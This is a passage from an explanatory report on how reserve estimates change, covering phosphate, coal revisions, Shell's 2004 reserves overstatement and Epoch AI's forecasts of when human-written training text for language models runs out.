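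The study's main estimate is 346 years, with a range of 222 to 458. The consultants divided the reserve base, rather than reserves, by expected production. Their reserve base includes all rock that present technology could turn into a usable product, even if nobody could do so profitably today. They reasoned that a shortage would raise prices and make the unprofitable rock worth mining. In the central case, production rises to 86 million tonnes of P2O5 a year by 2050 and then stays constant for three centuries. The reserve base is a more sensible stock to divide than reserves, though no one can forecast demand so far ahead.

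### What happened to the peak

Production reached 250 million tonnes of rock in 2025, already more than the 220 million that Cordell's group had expected at the peak in 2033. The grades may differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Production could still fall after 2033, for example if farmers used phosphate more efficiently. But it would be hard to blame such a fall on a shortage of rock, because the forecast was based on far too small a stock.

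In 2011, after the revision, Cordell and White moved their forecast of peak production to around 2070, with a range of 2051 to 2092. A fourfold increase in reserves can delay a bell-curve peak by only a few decades because production climbs much higher before it declines. Forecasts still disagreed after the revision, and two others from 2013 gave central dates of 2027 and 2084.

Michael Mew, a phosphate consultant, had objected to the shape of the curve. Hubbert's method suits oil because buyers can switch to other energy sources as oil becomes scarce. Phosphorus has no substitute, so Mew expected demand, and therefore output, to level off as population and food production did.

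Demand forecasts have also proved unreliable. A 2011 paper by Rosemarin and colleagues calculated how long 65 billion tonnes would last as consumption grew. If only population growth raised demand, consumption would reach 255 million tonnes a year by 2100. The Survey's estimate for 2025 is already nearly that high. The paper originally gave lifetimes of 172, 126 and 48 years for its three scenarios. Reviewers of the 2014 critique noticed that these seemed too short. Rosemarin and colleagues had mistakenly counted from 2100 instead of 2011. Correcting the error moved each exhaustion date 89 years later, giving lifetimes of 261, 215 and 137 years.

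### One country's reserves

The 2010 revision made exhaustion look more distant and dependence on Morocco look greater. Morocco's share of world reserves rose from 36 percent to 77 percent and is now 68 percent. Under Scholz and Wellmer's cautious recount, it would be 87 percent.

Exhaustion would develop over decades. Costs would rise as the best deposits ran down, and producers and farmers would have time to open poorer deposits, recycle phosphorus from manure and sewage, and waste less fertilizer. But if supply depends on one country, a war, an export ban or a single company's decision could cut off buyers within weeks. Large reserves elsewhere would not help much at first, because new mines take years to build. Morocco could not quickly make up for losses in other countries either. It would have to produce seven times as much as it does now to supply the whole world at the present rate.

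China mines 44 percent of the world's phosphate rock with about 5 percent of the reserves, while Morocco, where reserves are concentrated, mines 14 percent. A disruption in China would therefore remove more rock from the market today, but dependence on Morocco would grow if deposits elsewhere ran down. The dispute over Western Sahara affects little of the Moroccan total, since Bou Craa accounts for only about 2 percent of Van Kauwenbergh's estimate of Moroccan reserves.

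A shortage can arise even with centuries of reserves in the ground. Egypt has enough phosphate for about 500 years at its own rate of production, but it suspended exports, and rock prices surged. Le360's *IEA*, an account of findings by the International Energy Agency, reports that this helped push the price of the purified phosphoric acid used in batteries above $1,500 a tonne in early 2026. Conflict in the Middle East had also made sulfuric acid more expensive.

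The United States added phosphate rock to its list of critical minerals in November 2025. Florida's producers face shrinking reserves and poorer ore, and almost all American imports of the rock come from Peru. But in the 2026 summary that records the listing, Jasinski sees "no imminent shortages of phosphate rock" worldwide.

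## Coal and Shell: reserves that were revised downward

Estimates of oil and phosphate reserves have mostly grown. World coal reserves shrank for about two decades, even as coal prices rose.

| | Coal reserves, 1990 (billion tonnes) | Coal reserves, 2005 (billion tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 260.3 | 246.6 | −5% |
| Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan | 239.0 | 222.4 | −7% |
| China | 166.1 | 114.5 | −31% |
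| Australia | 90.4 | 78.5 | −13% |
| Germany | 78.7 | 6.7 | −91% |
| India (hard coal only) | 60.1 | 90.1 | +50% |
| South Africa | 54.8 | 48.8 | −11% |
| Poland | 39.7 | 14.0 | −65% |
| United Kingdom | 9.1 | 0.2 | −98% |
| Total | 998 | 822 | −18% |

Zittel and Schindler (2007) wrote *Coal* for the Energy Watch Group, which a German member of parliament had founded to study sustainable energy. They wanted to show that the world had less coal than most people thought, but they took their country figures from past editions of BP's annual review. BP reprints these figures from the World Energy Council, an international body that collects them from national committees every few years.

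Mining explains less than half of the fall. At the 2002 rate of 4.8 billion tonnes a year, the whole world would have mined about 72 billion tonnes over those fifteen years, while reserves in these countries fell by 176 billion. Many countries also did not subtract what they mined from their reported reserves. China reported the same reserves from 1992 to 2005 while producing about 18 billion tonnes.

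Part of the fall in China's reported reserves came from reclassifying coal. In 1992 its reported reserves of hard coal, the kinds with the most energy, fell by 91 billion tonnes, while those of softer coal rose by 39 billion. Zittel and Schindler also present a chart of hard coal alone, which makes the total loss look much larger than it was.

### The world ratio

World coal reserves at the end of 2002 were 909 billion tonnes, or 188 years of production. The World Energy Council (2013) later put them at 869 billion tonnes, or about 115 years of production, which implies production of about 7.6 billion tonnes a year.

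| | Reserves (billion tonnes) | Production a year (billion tonnes) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 909 | 4.8 | 188 |
| 2013 survey | 869 | about 7.6 | about 115 |
| End of 2020 (BP) | 1,074 | about 7.7 | 139 |

The ratio fell by 73 years between the first two rows. If reserves had stayed at 909 billion tonnes, growth in production alone would have lowered it to 120 years. So higher production accounts for about 68 of the 73 years and lower reserves for about 5. The 2002 total already included most of the big cuts to reserves.

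BP's figures for 2005 repeated the reserves of 2002 without a new survey. Measured by energy content, with a tonne of soft coal counted as half a tonne of hard coal, the reserves-to-production ratio for 2005 was about 160 years. The ratio had fallen since 2002 only because production rose.

Zittel and Schindler took the downward revisions as a warning about future supply. Germany's geological institute had cut its estimate of world coal *resources* by more than half since 1980, so they saw little chance that resources would replenish reserves. They treated reported reserves as an upper limit and forecast that production would peak around 2025, at best 30 percent above its 2005 level. Production had already reached about that level by the 2013 survey, and both production and reported reserves have risen since. Although the estimates really had changed, the cuts were a poor guide to how much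 coal the world could mine.

### German hard coal

In 1980 the World Energy Council listed 23.9 billion tonnes of recoverable hard coal in Germany. More than twenty years later, the figure was still 23 billion. Then, in its 2004 survey, the Council cut it to 183 million tonnes, a reduction of 99 percent. German mines had produced 29.2 million tonnes in 2002, so the R/P ratio fell from almost 790 years to about six.

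The World Energy Council's *2004 Survey of Energy Resources* attributes the change to Germany's reassessment of its coal, since the earlier totals had contained "large amounts of speculative resources". Much of the tonnage moved from proved reserves into categories for additional coal, with no physical loss of coal.

Cost is the other part of the explanation. The Council's definition of reserves requires that producers be able to recover the coal under present and expected economic conditions. German hard coal lay more than 900 meters down, and imported coal cost about 70 percent less than it cost to mine, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. The government made up the difference, at a cost of roughly €100 billion since 1980. Production had fallen from 151.4 million tonnes in 1956 to 25.8 million in 2003, as BGR's *How much coal is left?* records. (BGR is the German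 geological institute.)

A reserves figure that barely changes while an industry shrinks like this cannot have been tested against costs. The 23 billion tonnes were most likely an old count of coal that geologists had mapped or presumed, repeated from one survey to the next. This is partly an inference, because no agency published a breakdown of what it removed and why. Even the remaining 183 million tonnes depended on subsidies, so a strict reading of the definition might have reduced reserves to zero. Germany closed its last hard coal mine in 2018.

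The same survey cut German lignite reserves, a soft brown coal, from 43 billion tonnes to 6.6 billion. Together, the two cuts of 2004 removed 59 billion tonnes, enough to lower the world ratio by 12 years. But Germany's total coal reserves in BP's figures rose from 6.7 to 40.7 billion tonnes between 2009 and 2010, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Germany and coal*, and nearly all of that was lignite.

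Botswana's reported coal reserves fell from 3.5 billion tonnes in the 1980 survey to 40 million in 2004 because the scope of the estimate narrowed. The World Energy Council explains that the new figure covers only the coal that the country's one working mine can extract profitably. Zittel and Schindler list this among the dramatic downgrades, but Botswana still reported 3.3 billion tonnes in the ground.

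### The "250 years" of American coal

American coal reserves of 247 billion tonnes were about 250 times the country's consumption in 2002, so people often said that the United States had 250 years of coal left. In 2007 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined this claim in a report on coal research.

The National Research Council's *Coal* (2007) concluded that there was probably enough coal for more than 100 years at current production. But the report could not confirm a 250-year supply, according to a passage quoted in Global Energy Monitor's *Coal reserves*. It warned that faster production and more detailed reserve analysis could reduce the number of years. A commentary on the report in the environmental magazine Grist called the national estimates "scandalously bad" because the data and methods dated from the early 1970s.

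The German problem can arise from the way reserves are estimated. Government analysts start with mapped coal that is thick and shallow enough to mine. They then subtract coal that seems unavailable or unprofitable and apply an assumed recovery rate to the rest. Where nobody is mining, they have little to check their assumptions against.

Illinois, Wyoming and Montana hold about 60 percent of American coal reserves. Production in Illinois fell by half over the twenty years before 2007, and Zittel and Schindler suggest that the coal's high sulfur content was why. Production in Montana hardly grew. Its coal is high in sodium, its customers are far away, and ranchers oppose new mines. The 250 years of reserves therefore include a great deal of coal that no company has shown it can sell. The reserve figures may still be right, since cheaper coal from Wyoming could have kept both states' coal in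 the ground for now.

### Shell's missing fifth

Governments compiled the coal figures and faced few consequences for errors. Oil companies that sell shares in the United States have to follow the SEC's rules for reporting reserves, but Shell, one of the largest, broke them for years.

On January 9, 2004, Royal Dutch/Shell announced it would remove 3.9 billion barrels from its proved reserves, a fifth of the total. Shell's *Proved reserve recategorisation following internal review* (2004) breaks this down into 2.7 billion barrels of oil and related liquids, and natural gas with the energy of another 1.2 billion barrels of oil. More than 90 percent was "undeveloped", meaning the company still had to drill new wells or spend heavily to produce it.

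By May the reduction had grown to 4.47 billion barrels, or 23 percent. Dittrick (2005) reported in *Royal Dutch/Shell cuts reserves again* that a further cut in February 2005 brought the total reduction to 5.87 billion barrels, or 30 percent of the original figure. Shell's R/P ratio had been 13.3 years at the end of 2002, before any of the cuts. Two years later, the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated it at 8.5 years.

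Shell's proved reserves had to meet the SEC's definition, which required "reasonable certainty". In 2000 and 2001 the agency's staff explained what this meant for undeveloped fields. A company needed evidence of a market, a commitment to build the necessary equipment, and good reason to expect any government licenses to be renewed. Shell's internal guidelines required neither a market nor a commitment until September 2003, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004).

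Shell had also loosened its guidelines in 1998. It told its local companies to raise proved reserves to the "expectation" volume, the best estimate rather than the cautious one, for fields that had already produced a good part of their oil. The change added more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001 without any drilling, and Shell disclosed it in one vague sentence about refined estimation methods. It also closed the gap between the cautious and best estimates, which normally allows proved reserves to grow.

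Three places accounted for at least half of the overstatement:

- **Australia.** In 1997 Shell counted more than 550 million barrels' worth of gas in Gorgon, an offshore field discovered in 1980. It had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no decision to invest. None of its partners in the field had counted any of the gas as proved.
- **Nigeria.** Shell could not produce all its proved oil before its licenses expired unless output rose steeply. Managers heard in January 2000 that the production forecasts looked "reverse engineered" to support the reserves. They stopped adding new reserves but removed none.
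- **Oman.** At the end of 2000 Shell added 251 million barrels under the 1998 guidelines. Production began to fall sharply within months, yet Shell kept the reserves on its books by assuming that output would hold steady until 2012.

### Why nobody corrected it sooner

Investors watched the reserves replacement ratio, a company's additions to reserves divided by its production. Shell had done worse than its competitors on this measure before 1998. It then reported replacing 100 percent of its production from 1998 to 2002, but the corrected figure was about 80 percent. For 1999 alone, it reported 56 percent. The corrected figure was −5 percent, because removals had exceeded additions.

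Reserves also counted toward the performance scorecards that affected managers' pay. The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell, which investigated for the company's audit committee, recommended removing them. Its summary, in Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004), quotes senior managers' emails. In February 2002 the head of exploration and production, Walter van de Vijver, warned that up to 2.3 billion barrels might not meet the rules. Three months later the chairman, Sir Philip Watts, told him to leave "no stone unturned" to replace more than 100 percent of that year's production. In November 2003 van de Vijver wrote that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the problem.

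The main internal check was one retired engineer who worked part-time, visited each operation about once every four years, and reported to the managers whose figures he audited.

Shell also had a reason to keep reserves on its books once it had recorded them. Removing Gorgon would have produced a large and visible loss, and an employee told the investigators that it was "too big to swallow". Shell's guidelines recommended caution in removing reserves, to avoid fluctuations. This approach makes a sudden collapse likely, because the company adds reserves as soon as someone can argue for them but keeps doubtful volumes until it has to remove them all at once.

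Shell paid a $120 million penalty to the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. The UK's Financial Services Authority fined it £17 million, noting that shares in its British parent company had fallen 7.5 percent on the day of the first announcement (statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse*, 2004). Watts's lawyers disputed the British findings. They argued that none of the earlier warnings had said that the reserves were false or that Shell should remove them, and the regulators took no action against him, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Regulatory rulings on Shell's reserves*.

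Most of the oil and gas was still there. Shell said in April 2004 that its estimate of what it would eventually recover had not materially changed, and it expected to count about 85 percent of the removed volumes as proved again within a decade. Shell had a stake in this claim, but Gorgon partly supports it. The project began exporting gas in 2016, though that was 19 years after Shell had first called the gas proved. The claim is weaker for Oman, where 249 million of the 393 million barrels that Shell removed did not belong to any identified project, and the fields were producing less than engineers had expected.

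### When to expect a downward revision

The German coal and Shell reserve figures both included material that nobody had shown to be worth extracting. That is the best warning sign in these cases, and it also applies to Iraq's phosphate, most of which was removed from the reserve tables within two years of being listed.

Age makes the problem worse, because costs and competitors change while the reserve figure stays the same. An old figure can also be too low. Vietnam and Afghanistan each reported unchanged coal reserves from 1965 onward, and Zittel and Schindler think those figures are probably too low. The German figure was vulnerable to downward revision because it counted tonnage generously and nobody tested it while imports became much cheaper.

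The third warning sign is an incentive to report high reserves. Shell's managers had this incentive, as did OPEC's members when quotas depended partly on reserves. Shell had to correct its figures because a regulator could punish it, but no regulator could punish an OPEC government. So a reserve figure may have stayed high only because nobody could challenge it.

A very high R/P ratio is a reason to check for these problems, because it suggests that most of the reserve figure came from a geological survey. The World Energy Council argued in 2013 that coal reserves are often *underestimated*, because mining companies plan only a short way ahead and have little incentive to prove more. Adelman made the same argument about oil. It is sound for reserves that companies have paid to prove, but companies that plan a short way ahead do not prove 790 years of coal. Checking for high ratios would not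 have caught the problem at Shell, whose ratio of 13.3 years looked ordinary.

Readers rarely hear about downward revisions. Kern River is famous because it produced far more oil than early estimates allowed, while a deposit that produces less than expected closes and is forgotten. Porter's list of failed predictions consists of forecasts of too little oil. According to Zittel and Schindler, Germany's 2004 reserve cut went almost unnoticed, even though Germans were debating the future of coal mining at the time.

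The remedy is to count every case in a group chosen in advance, as Tennyson did for California's giant oil fields, where strong late growth was the exception. Among the nine coal producers in the table, only India's reserves grew after 1990. The starting year also affects the result, because India's reported reserves jumped from 12.6 to 60.1 billion tonnes just before 1990. Starting in 1987 reduces the combined fall from 18 to 12 percent.

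## Human-written text for AI: the forecasts of 2022 and 2024

AI developers train language models on text that people have written. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Epoch AI, expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to 2028 in a new version of the paper, mainly because they had changed their view of which text was good enough to use.

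### Why language models need more text

A language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they run trillions of tokens through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make those predictions more accurate.

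Researchers have found a fairly regular relationship between a model's error and what goes into it. The part of the error that training can remove is roughly

L = A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A bigger model shrinks the first term, and more text shrinks the second. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding text eventually gains almost nothing, because the second term does not change.

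Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that developers get the best model from a fixed number of operations by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 200 billion tokens. With 100 times the computing power, the best choice is ten times the parameters and ten times the text. So as developers bought more chips, they also wanted more text.

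Epoch AI lists the training dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at about 370 billion tokens and the one for Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024) at 15 trillion. That is a fortyfold increase in four years, and the amount people write did not grow as fast.

### Counting the good text in 2022

For the 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues divided text into two grades. High-quality text included books, scientific papers, computer code and the better-quality parts of the web, while nearly everything else people put online counted as low-quality. They directly estimated the amount of text in three of the high-quality sources.

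| Source | Trillion words |
|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.3 to 4.2 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Digitized books | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| Sum | 1.5 to 7.0 |

These sources made up 30 to 50 percent of the high-quality data in the training datasets of the time, so the 2022 paper scaled up their combined word count to estimate the total. Combining the extremes would give a range of 3 to 23 trillion words, but the published range was 4.6 to 17 trillion.

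Some of the inputs were little more than guesses. The appendix extrapolates the number of books published each year from a 1996 figure, with the comment "But I don't trust this estimate." The scaling step is a bigger weakness because it relied on the share of web text in a good dataset staying roughly where developers had set it by 2022. The estimate of supply therefore depended on the mix of data then in use, much as copper reserves in 1970 depended on what the mining industry had so far found worth measuring.

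Villalobos and colleagues estimated when text would run out by projecting the size of training datasets from past growth in datasets and, separately, from expected growth in computing power. In both projections, high-quality text ran out in 2024, and the 90 percent ranges ended before 2026. Low-quality text would last until about 2032 on the first projection and 2040 on the second, which they summarized as between 2030 and 2050.

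### How the 2024 version counted

The new version started with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Google does not publish the size of its index, so the authors estimated it from search results. They chose 100 words, measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contained each one, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

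That was in fact their median estimate. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which allowed for uncertainty in each of these inputs, gave a slightly higher median of 510 trillion. This is the raw stock, before any adjustment for quality. They made similar estimates for other pools of data.

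| Pool | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | about 760 | rough |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | rough |
| Email | about 625 | rough |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | none given |
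| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | none given |

These pools overlap, so adding up the rows would count some text twice.

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-gibberish. From two experiments on filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss in a model's performance. They also allowed for training over several epochs, or full passes through the dataset, because a model still learns something from a page the second time. Other researchers had put the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the original dataset. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at five times, because getting more would take a wasteful number of passes.

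Taking the middle of each range on a ratio scale, so that 20 percent is the middle of 10 and 40, reproduces their result:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 325 trillion tokens

Epoch AI reports a two- to fivefold gain from repetition, and 3.2 is the middle of that range. It estimates the effective stock, the amount after both adjustments, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

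### What moved the estimate

The 2022 paper counted words and the 2024 version counted tokens. At 0.8 words per token, the 2022 range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words equals 5.8 to 21 trillion tokens, with a middle value of about 11 trillion. Comparing the two versions' figures without this conversion would overstate the revision by a quarter.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as usable | Books, papers, code and a limited share of web text | Filtered text from the whole indexed web |
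| Gain from repetition | Not counted | Up to fivefold |
| Stock (trillion tokens) | 5.8 to 21 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Central estimate (trillion tokens) | about 11 | about 300 |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | 2023 to 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The central estimate rose almost thirtyfold, to 300 trillion tokens. Filtered web text made the largest difference. A fifth of the indexed web is about 100 trillion tokens, roughly nine times the high-quality stock of 2022, and repetition tripled that. Epoch AI instead starts from 10 trillion tokens and attributes a fivefold increase to web text and a further two- to fivefold increase to repetition. Those factors give 100 to 250 trillion, a little short of 300 trillion, so they are probably rounded. In both accounts, repetition contributed no more than web text.

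The estimate of usable text rose because researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked collections, so text that had counted as low-quality moved into the usable category. The increase did not come from discovering a new part of the web. The 2022 appendix had already put the indexed web at between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion words, and the new figure of 510 trillion tokens, or about 410 trillion words, lies inside that range.

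This resembles the decision to count Canada's oil sands, which also added a known but previously excluded deposit to the total. The case for the change was stronger here, because developers were already using the material. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in 2022. Meta released the model in April 2024, close to the first forecast's median date for exhausting the stock. The forecast had therefore been about right on demand, but it had left usable text out of the stock.

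### Calculating the date by hand

The data runway is the time until the largest training dataset equals the effective stock of text. If the largest dataset now has D tokens and grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches a stock of S tokens after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(G) years

Villalobos and colleagues estimated from about 80 language models that datasets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. They expected the stock to grow too, but by no more than 10 percent a year, so 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become roughly 400 trillion by the time developers caught up. From Llama 3's 15 trillion, the calculation is

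ln(400/15) / ln(2.4) = 3.28 / 0.875 ≈ 3.75 years

Counting from April 2024, that gives the beginning of 2028, in line with the published median.

An estimate based on computing power gives a similar result. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which takes about 5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. If the largest training runs quadruple in size every year, they will reach 5 × 10^28 operations in late 2028.

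In the formula, the size of the stock matters little when use grows this fast. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by about 0.8 years, and making it ten times as large delays exhaustion by about 2.6 years. The table gives the number of years use takes to grow from 15 trillion tokens to the size of several stocks, at four growth rates.

| Effective stock (trillion tokens) | ×1.9 a year | ×2.4 a year | ×2.7 a year | ×3.7 a year |
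|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 800 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

The same arithmetic explains why the 2024 revision moved the date so little. When use grows 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold increase in the stock delays full use by ln(30)/ln(2.4), or 3.9 years, which is almost exactly the shift from 2024 to 2028. By contrast, when the estimate of phosphate reserves quadrupled, the R/P ratio also quadrupled, because that calculation held production constant.

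It also means that large errors in the estimated stock move the exhaustion date by only a few years. Google reports about twice as many results through its programming interface as on its ordinary search page. The estimate uses the higher counts; using the lower ones would halve the stock and make the date 0.8 years earlier. If developers could use only Common Crawl, which they can download, the stock would be a quarter of the size and the date about a year and a half earlier. The 95 percent range for the size of the indexed web spans a factor of 16, which corresponds to a 3.2-year range in the date.

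The growth rate deserves at least as much scrutiny, and Epoch AI has published several values for it. The 2024 paper used a factor of 2.4 a year, with a range from 1.9 to 3.0. Epoch AI's web page on datasets gives 3.7 for language models, which would bring the date forward to late 2026, and a 2025 report gives 2.7. The choice of starting point can explain a gap this large. The factor was about 2.6 a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3, but about 4 when measured from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on about 11 billion tokens in 2019.

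A dataset of 15 trillion tokens that grew by a factor of 2.4 a year would exceed the whole web's 3,100 trillion tokens in just over six years, so growth at that rate cannot last long.

### Overtraining

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio for a developer who cares only about the cost of training. But a company that sells access to a model also has to run it, and a smaller model costs less to run. Many companies therefore overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than they would if only the cost of training mattered.

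Suppose a company could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. If it overtrains by a factor of five, it uses 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. To keep the training compute, 6 × N × D, the same, it has to divide the parameters by √5 and multiply the text by √5, which gives about 45 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model performs slightly worse, but each token it produces takes 55 percent less computing.

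Fivefold overtraining thus needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. At a growth factor of 2.4 a year, this brings the date forward by 0.9 years. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much text, which brings the date forward by 2.6 years. Epoch AI projected dates of 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. It derived these levels of overtraining from a simple model of profits, in which the best level depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Nobody had good data on either response, so the result shows what could be profitable more than what companies were likely to do.

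These adjustments apply to the projection from computing power, which assumes no overtraining. Applying them to the hand calculation above would count some overtraining twice, because that calculation starts from the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 214 tokens per parameter, almost 11 times the standard ratio.

A developer short of text can also do the reverse and train a larger model on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could deliver the same gains as up to 100 times more computing power under normal scaling, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. By their estimate, a developer with no other source of data could keep improving its models for three to six years after the exhaustion date, more slowly each year, before progress levelled off.

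### Private text

The indexed web excludes most of what people write to each other. To estimate the text on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues took several well-known sites and divided the amount of text on each by its share of web traffic. Facebook, with about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6 percent of traffic, gave a total of about 3,000 trillion. Reddit, an open site included as a check, gave only 140 trillion. They chose a middle value of 760 trillion and said it was accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

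For instant messages, they started from the 100 billion messages a day that the company now called Meta handled in 2020, and from a sample of WhatsApp messages that averaged 5.66 words. They converted this to 4.5 tokens, which multiplies by 0.8 where it should divide. At 0.8 words per token, the average message has about 7 tokens, and the yearly total is about 260 trillion tokens rather than 165 trillion. The slip resembles the confusion between cubic meters and tonnes in the phosphate literature, though it matters much less here because the total was so rough already. (For email, the same appendix makes the conversion correctly.)

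Adding closed platforms and messages to a high estimate of the indexed web brought the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. The authors calculated that the added text would delay full use by about a year and a half. The formula gives a delay of 1.3 years if the starting stock is 1,000 trillion tokens and 2 years if it is 510 trillion.

They doubted that developers would get even that much. Using private messages would be "a grave violation" of users' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be worse than ordinary web pages, and it belongs to competing companies that have little reason to pool it. In mining terms, most of it is a resource that nobody can currently count as a reserve. Any single company's share would delay the date it runs out of text by less than the total suggests.

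### Why this is not a reserves-to-production ratio

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that depletes finite natural resources, according to Fortune (2024). The comparison is misleading about depletion. A refinery uses up its oil, but a web page is still available after a developer trains a model on it, and both the developer and its competitors can train other models on the same page.

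The forecasts therefore compare the stock with the size of a single dataset, whereas an R/P ratio compares it with a yearly flow that removes material. If datasets stopped growing at 15 trillion tokens, they would never exhaust the stock. Treating the same numbers as reserves of 400 trillion and production of 15 trillion a year would give a meaningless ratio of about 27 years.

Training does not use up text, but this barely affects the exhaustion date while datasets are growing this fast. If each year's training did destroy the text, the growth formula from the start of this report would give 3.65 years instead of 3.75, because nearly all the use comes at the end. A mine closes when its ore runs out, but developers who reach the limit of the stock still have all the text and can go on training better models with it. They only lose the option of improving a model by adding more fresh text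 of the same kind.

A shortage of a physical resource normally also raises its price for everyone, but a shortage of text first affects whoever trains the largest models. A university group working with a trillion tokens may never notice it.

### What the authors expected to happen

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues warned that data might become the main bottleneck and slow progress in AI, but they gave "multiple reasons to doubt" that the trends would continue, including better methods for learning from less data. They were more optimistic in 2024. They still argued that public human text could not sustain scaling beyond the decade, but thought developers would probably overcome the bottleneck by using AI-generated text, learning from other kinds of data, and getting more out of each token.

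Epoch AI reported that better training methods had been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Part of that came from using data more efficiently, though Epoch AI did not know how much, and it thought such gains might compensate for the limit on text. AI companies had also spent far more on chips than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became scarce. Adelman had similarly described oil companies as renewing their reserves when there was enough inducement to invest. For text, in 2024, this was still a prediction about methods that had mostly worked in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

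News coverage left out much of this. In April 2024, Stanford University's annual AI Index repeated the old forecast that developers could run out of new text by the end of that year. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that the study's leader did not expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade. When the revised forecast appeared in June, the Associated Press published *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (O'Brien, 2024), with a headline ending "as early as 2026". The story gave the range as 2026 to 2032. The year in the headline was the early end of an 80 percent interval, and the median was 2028.

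### Later revisions

The date moved again within three months. In August 2024, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, which put the "data wall" for text about five years away, in 2029. The analysis used no new evidence about the supply. It compared the largest known dataset, of 15 trillion tokens, with the roughly 500 trillion on the indexed web, without adjusting for quality or repetition. It also assumed that computing power would quadruple every year. The best dataset size grows with the square root of computing power, so datasets would only double each year. This slower growth in demand accounts for most of the extra year.

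The August analysis also counted images, video and audio, which raised the effective total to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens. The result depends heavily on how many tokens an image is worth. The June paper had used about 30, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred. The August analysis used 22, although one model of the time encoded each image as 1,024 tokens. As with phosphate ore and concentrate, the conversion rate can matter as much as the quantity, and nobody had established the right rate for images.

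By September 2025, Epoch AI had separated the two questions in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, which has a section headed "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". Epoch kept its estimate of the stock of public text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and calculated that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially with overtraining. Other kinds of data might enlarge the stock tenfold or more. Epoch also noted that developers were using more computing power to train models to reason, which needs far less human text. For one such model, DeepSeek's R1, it cited an estimate that tens of millions of human-written tokens had led to trillions of generated ones. If training continued to shift in that direction, the growth rate in the formula would fall, and developers would use up the public text later, even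 if the stock did not grow.

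## Filtering, extraction and repetition: getting more from the same text

AI developers discard nearly all the web text they collect. In 2024, researchers released a public pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and built a training set from it that kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 percent. Oil companies raised the recovery factor of old fields with steam and extra wells. AI researchers can similarly recover more usable text from the same web pages, get more learning out of each token, or train models in ways that need less text. How far each gain moves an exhaustion date depends on its size and on whether developers can repeat it.

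### From web crawl to training set

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from all of the roughly 200 billion pages that Common Crawl, the free web archive, had collected before 2023. They published each step of turning the pages into a training set.

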